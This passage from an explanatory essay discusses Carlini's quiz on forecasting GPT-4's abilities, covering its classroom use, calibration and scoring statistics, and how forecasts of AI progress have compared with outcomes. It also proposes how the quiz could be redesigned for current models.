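At least one university course has used Carlini's quiz. In spring 2025 the instructor of HUM 230, a humanities course at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, chose it as a simple replacement for a cancelled lab. Students worked through the prompts, posted their results and wrote a couple of sentences about how it went. The instructor asked whether the model had done better or worse than they predicted, and whether they had stuck to 50-50 or made assumptions about which tasks it would be good at.

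One student wrote that GPT-4 had performed about as expected. The student started with assumptions about GPT-4's strengths and adjusted the probabilities as its responses came in, after noticing that it recalled facts well but struggled with complex logic. This is a sensible approach, but the student gave no score, so we can't tell whether the adjustments helped. It is also easy to feel that results were about as expected after seeing them.

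The instructor also asked for the probability that "ChatGPT" would answer correctly. By 2025 ChatGPT ran on newer models than the GPT-4 of March 2023, so students who relied on their experience with ChatGPT may have been forecasting the wrong model.

No other course or workshop seems to have publicly documented using the quiz. Its only known use in research is the citation in the PredictaBoard paper. Other teachers may well have used it without writing about it, but there is no evidence of wide adoption.

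### What players practise

On the results page, Carlini says he hopes players have learned about the capabilities of models like GPT-4 and, equally important, about their own calibration. The calibration lesson has stayed much more useful over time than the one about capabilities.

Players have to commit to a number before seeing GPT-4's answer, so someone who entered 0.95 can't claim to have had doubts all along when GPT-4 picks a losing square in tic-tac-toe. In his 2024 essay on forecasting AI, Carlini complains that people in public debate say "AIs can never reason", which nobody can refute, and avoid claims as definite as "no AI will ever beat a human at Go".

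Weak evidence suggests that writing numbers down helps. The researcher who checked the MATH and MMLU forecasts in 2023 had thought a year earlier that AI experts were even worse than general forecasters at anticipating progress. In 2023 the experts did better. The researcher suspected this was partly because they had put in more effort. Their earlier forecasts had been hallway conversations, while the later ones were formal probabilities with a small payment for accuracy. However, experts who bother to register a forecast may be better forecasters anyway.

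The quiz also gives feedback within seconds, so gross over-confidence shows up quickly. A well-calibrated player who enters 0.95 ten times will be wrong three or more times only about 1% of the time. Player A, whose results page appeared earlier, was wrong on three of 13 forecasts made at 0.999 confidence. If the questions were independent, a calibrated player would do that badly about three times in ten million.

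Twenty-eight questions are much less use for measuring skill. If a player has a 50% chance of leaning the right way on each question, the standard error of their share of correct calls is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 28) = 0.094,

or about 9 percentage points. Roughly one player in six who decided every question by coin flip would get at least 17 of the 28 right, which is 61%. Someone who really does lean the right way 60% of the time would need about 100 questions for that share to stand two standard errors above chance. The forecasting company Good Judgment happens to use the same number. According to Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, people must forecast at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider certifying them as Superforecasters, its term for its top forecasters.

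A class could get more out of the quiz by pooling its forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* notes that crowds typically score better than individuals. Students could check this by averaging the class's probabilities on each question, scoring those averages, and comparing the result with their own scores. However many students took part, they would still have only 28 questions about one old model.

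Teachers could also ask for a one-line reason before each number, because a player can be right for a bad reason. The researcher behind the MATH check had published a list of expected improvements a year in advance, and so could review the reasoning as well as the score. The list included most of the right causes but missed an important one, that larger models would also train on more data.

### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

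Players of the quiz forecast results that already exist, and the site reveals each answer immediately. A forecast about AI in 2030 also depends on things that have yet to happen, such as how much companies spend and which training methods work, and the forecaster may wait years to find out whether it was right.

Carlini turned to this second kind of forecast in November 2024 with a questionnaire of about 30 questions. Half ask for the probability that something will happen, and half ask for a range that the participant is 90% sure will contain the answer. An "AI system" here means anything that works without human input, including a language model that can search the internet or run programs, so the questions are about the best system anyone builds. Carlini offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to remind them of their forecasts and tell them how accurate they had been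 so far.

Participants can immediately see whether their answers differ from other people's, but this doesn't tell them whether they are right. Carlini planned a follow-up post with participants' explanations, but he does not seem to have published any scored results. He also wrote an essay about his own views, which Willison (2025) summarises in *19th March 2025* as a case for very wide error bars. Carlini would not be surprised if models beat human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only got steadily better and cheaper.

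Counting how many ranges contain the true value doesn't penalize ranges for being too wide. A calibrated person who gives 15 ranges at 90% confidence should capture the true value 13 or 14 times, but anyone can do that by giving absurdly wide ranges on most questions and absurdly narrow ones on the rest. A standard scoring rule for 90% ranges prevents this with a penalty equal to the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which it missed. Carlini doesn't say how he scores the ranges.

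The forecasts of AI progress scored so far have mostly underestimated it. In 2021, forecasters commissioned by the MATH researcher expected a score of 12.7% by mid-2022, but the result was 50.3%. In a separate 2022 tournament, superforecasters at first gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. It reached 69.6% by June 2023. The crowd on Metaculus did much better that year, so the error was avoidable.

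More recently, Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the misses were large:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
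| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this by December 2027 at 7%, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". That forecast gets a loss of 2.66 on the quiz's scale. If Todd had applied the quiz's lesson and halved the log-odds, the forecast would have been 22% and the loss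 would have fallen to 1.54, but he would still have expected the wrong outcome.

Lowering confidence only partly fixes this sort of error, because one person's forecasts can all be wrong for the same reason. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that Todd's forecasts often landed halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. When the fast trend continued, several of those forecasts turned out too low. In the quiz, however, the same player might be over-confident in either direction, too sure that GPT-4 will fail to program a game of tic-tac-toe and then too sure that it will find the right move in one.

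Shared causes also make a long list of forecasts less informative than it looks. Take the 15 or so yes/no questions in Carlini's questionnaire, and suppose that being right on one has a correlation of 0.3 with being right on any other. They are then worth only

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.3) = 2.9

independent questions. A participant with an excellent score in 2030 may simply have guessed the overall speed of progress correctly.

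Forecasters did not always underestimate change. Todd notes that most rightly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The scenario *AI 2027*, which describes very fast progress towards superhuman AI, was too fast overall. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and its later *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) revised this to about 70–90%. The project was grading its own scenario, though it had little to gain from marking it down. The scenario still underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

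In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the combined forecast of 413 people also erred in both directions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, rose faster than forecast, while public attention to AI grew more slowly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something close to the worldview of *AI 2027*, so it is not a neutral sample of AI progress.

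Forecasts about the future can also be hard to score. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After a run of AI proofs, the author decided the prediction had failed, but on a closer look found the case more ambiguous. One participant in the 2025 survey badly underestimated AI revenue, but suspected that the organisers' starting figure for 2024 was too low.

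### Repeating the quiz with a current model

Carlini warns on the opening page that August 2023 was "AGES ago in LLM time". A player who concludes from the quiz today that language models are bad at mathematics is right about GPT-4 at launch but badly wrong about current models. It is unclear whether anyone can still run the launch version. If OpenAI no longer offers it, nobody can rerun the questions to find out which recorded answers were flukes.

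The same 28 questions would be a poor test of a current model, because they and their reference answers have been on the web since 2023 and newer models may have seen them in training. A repeat needs fresh questions and a stated rule for choosing them. The organiser could collect several hundred tasks before running the model, then draw 100 or more at random. Because the questions would not be chosen for being surprising, the scores would better reflect performance on ordinary tasks.

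The organiser should also run the model many times on each question and publish the version, the settings, the tools it could use and the grading rules. On a question that the model solves 70% of the time, a player who enters 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76. The best possible forecast averages 0.61, so the other 0.15 comes from the player's forecasting error. An estimate of that 70% rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points with 20 runs and about 5 with 100.

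The 50-50 baseline would also need replacing. If a current model solves 85% of the new questions, someone who knows only that figure can enter 0.85 every time, without reading the questions, and get a mean loss of 0.42. A player with a mean loss of 0.55 would beat the old baseline of 0.69 but do worse than this simple strategy.

Players from different years should not share one ranking, because later entrants have seen more of what AI can do. The AI Futures Project reports that its own Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey, but eighth among the 138 people who forecast before OpenAI's o3 model. A new quiz should therefore record the date of every forecast.

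The organiser could also show the model's responses to a random half of the players and withhold them from the other half until the end. This would test whether feedback helps, which Carlini's averages cannot show. Both groups would answer the same questions, so any difference in their scores would come from the feedback or from chance.
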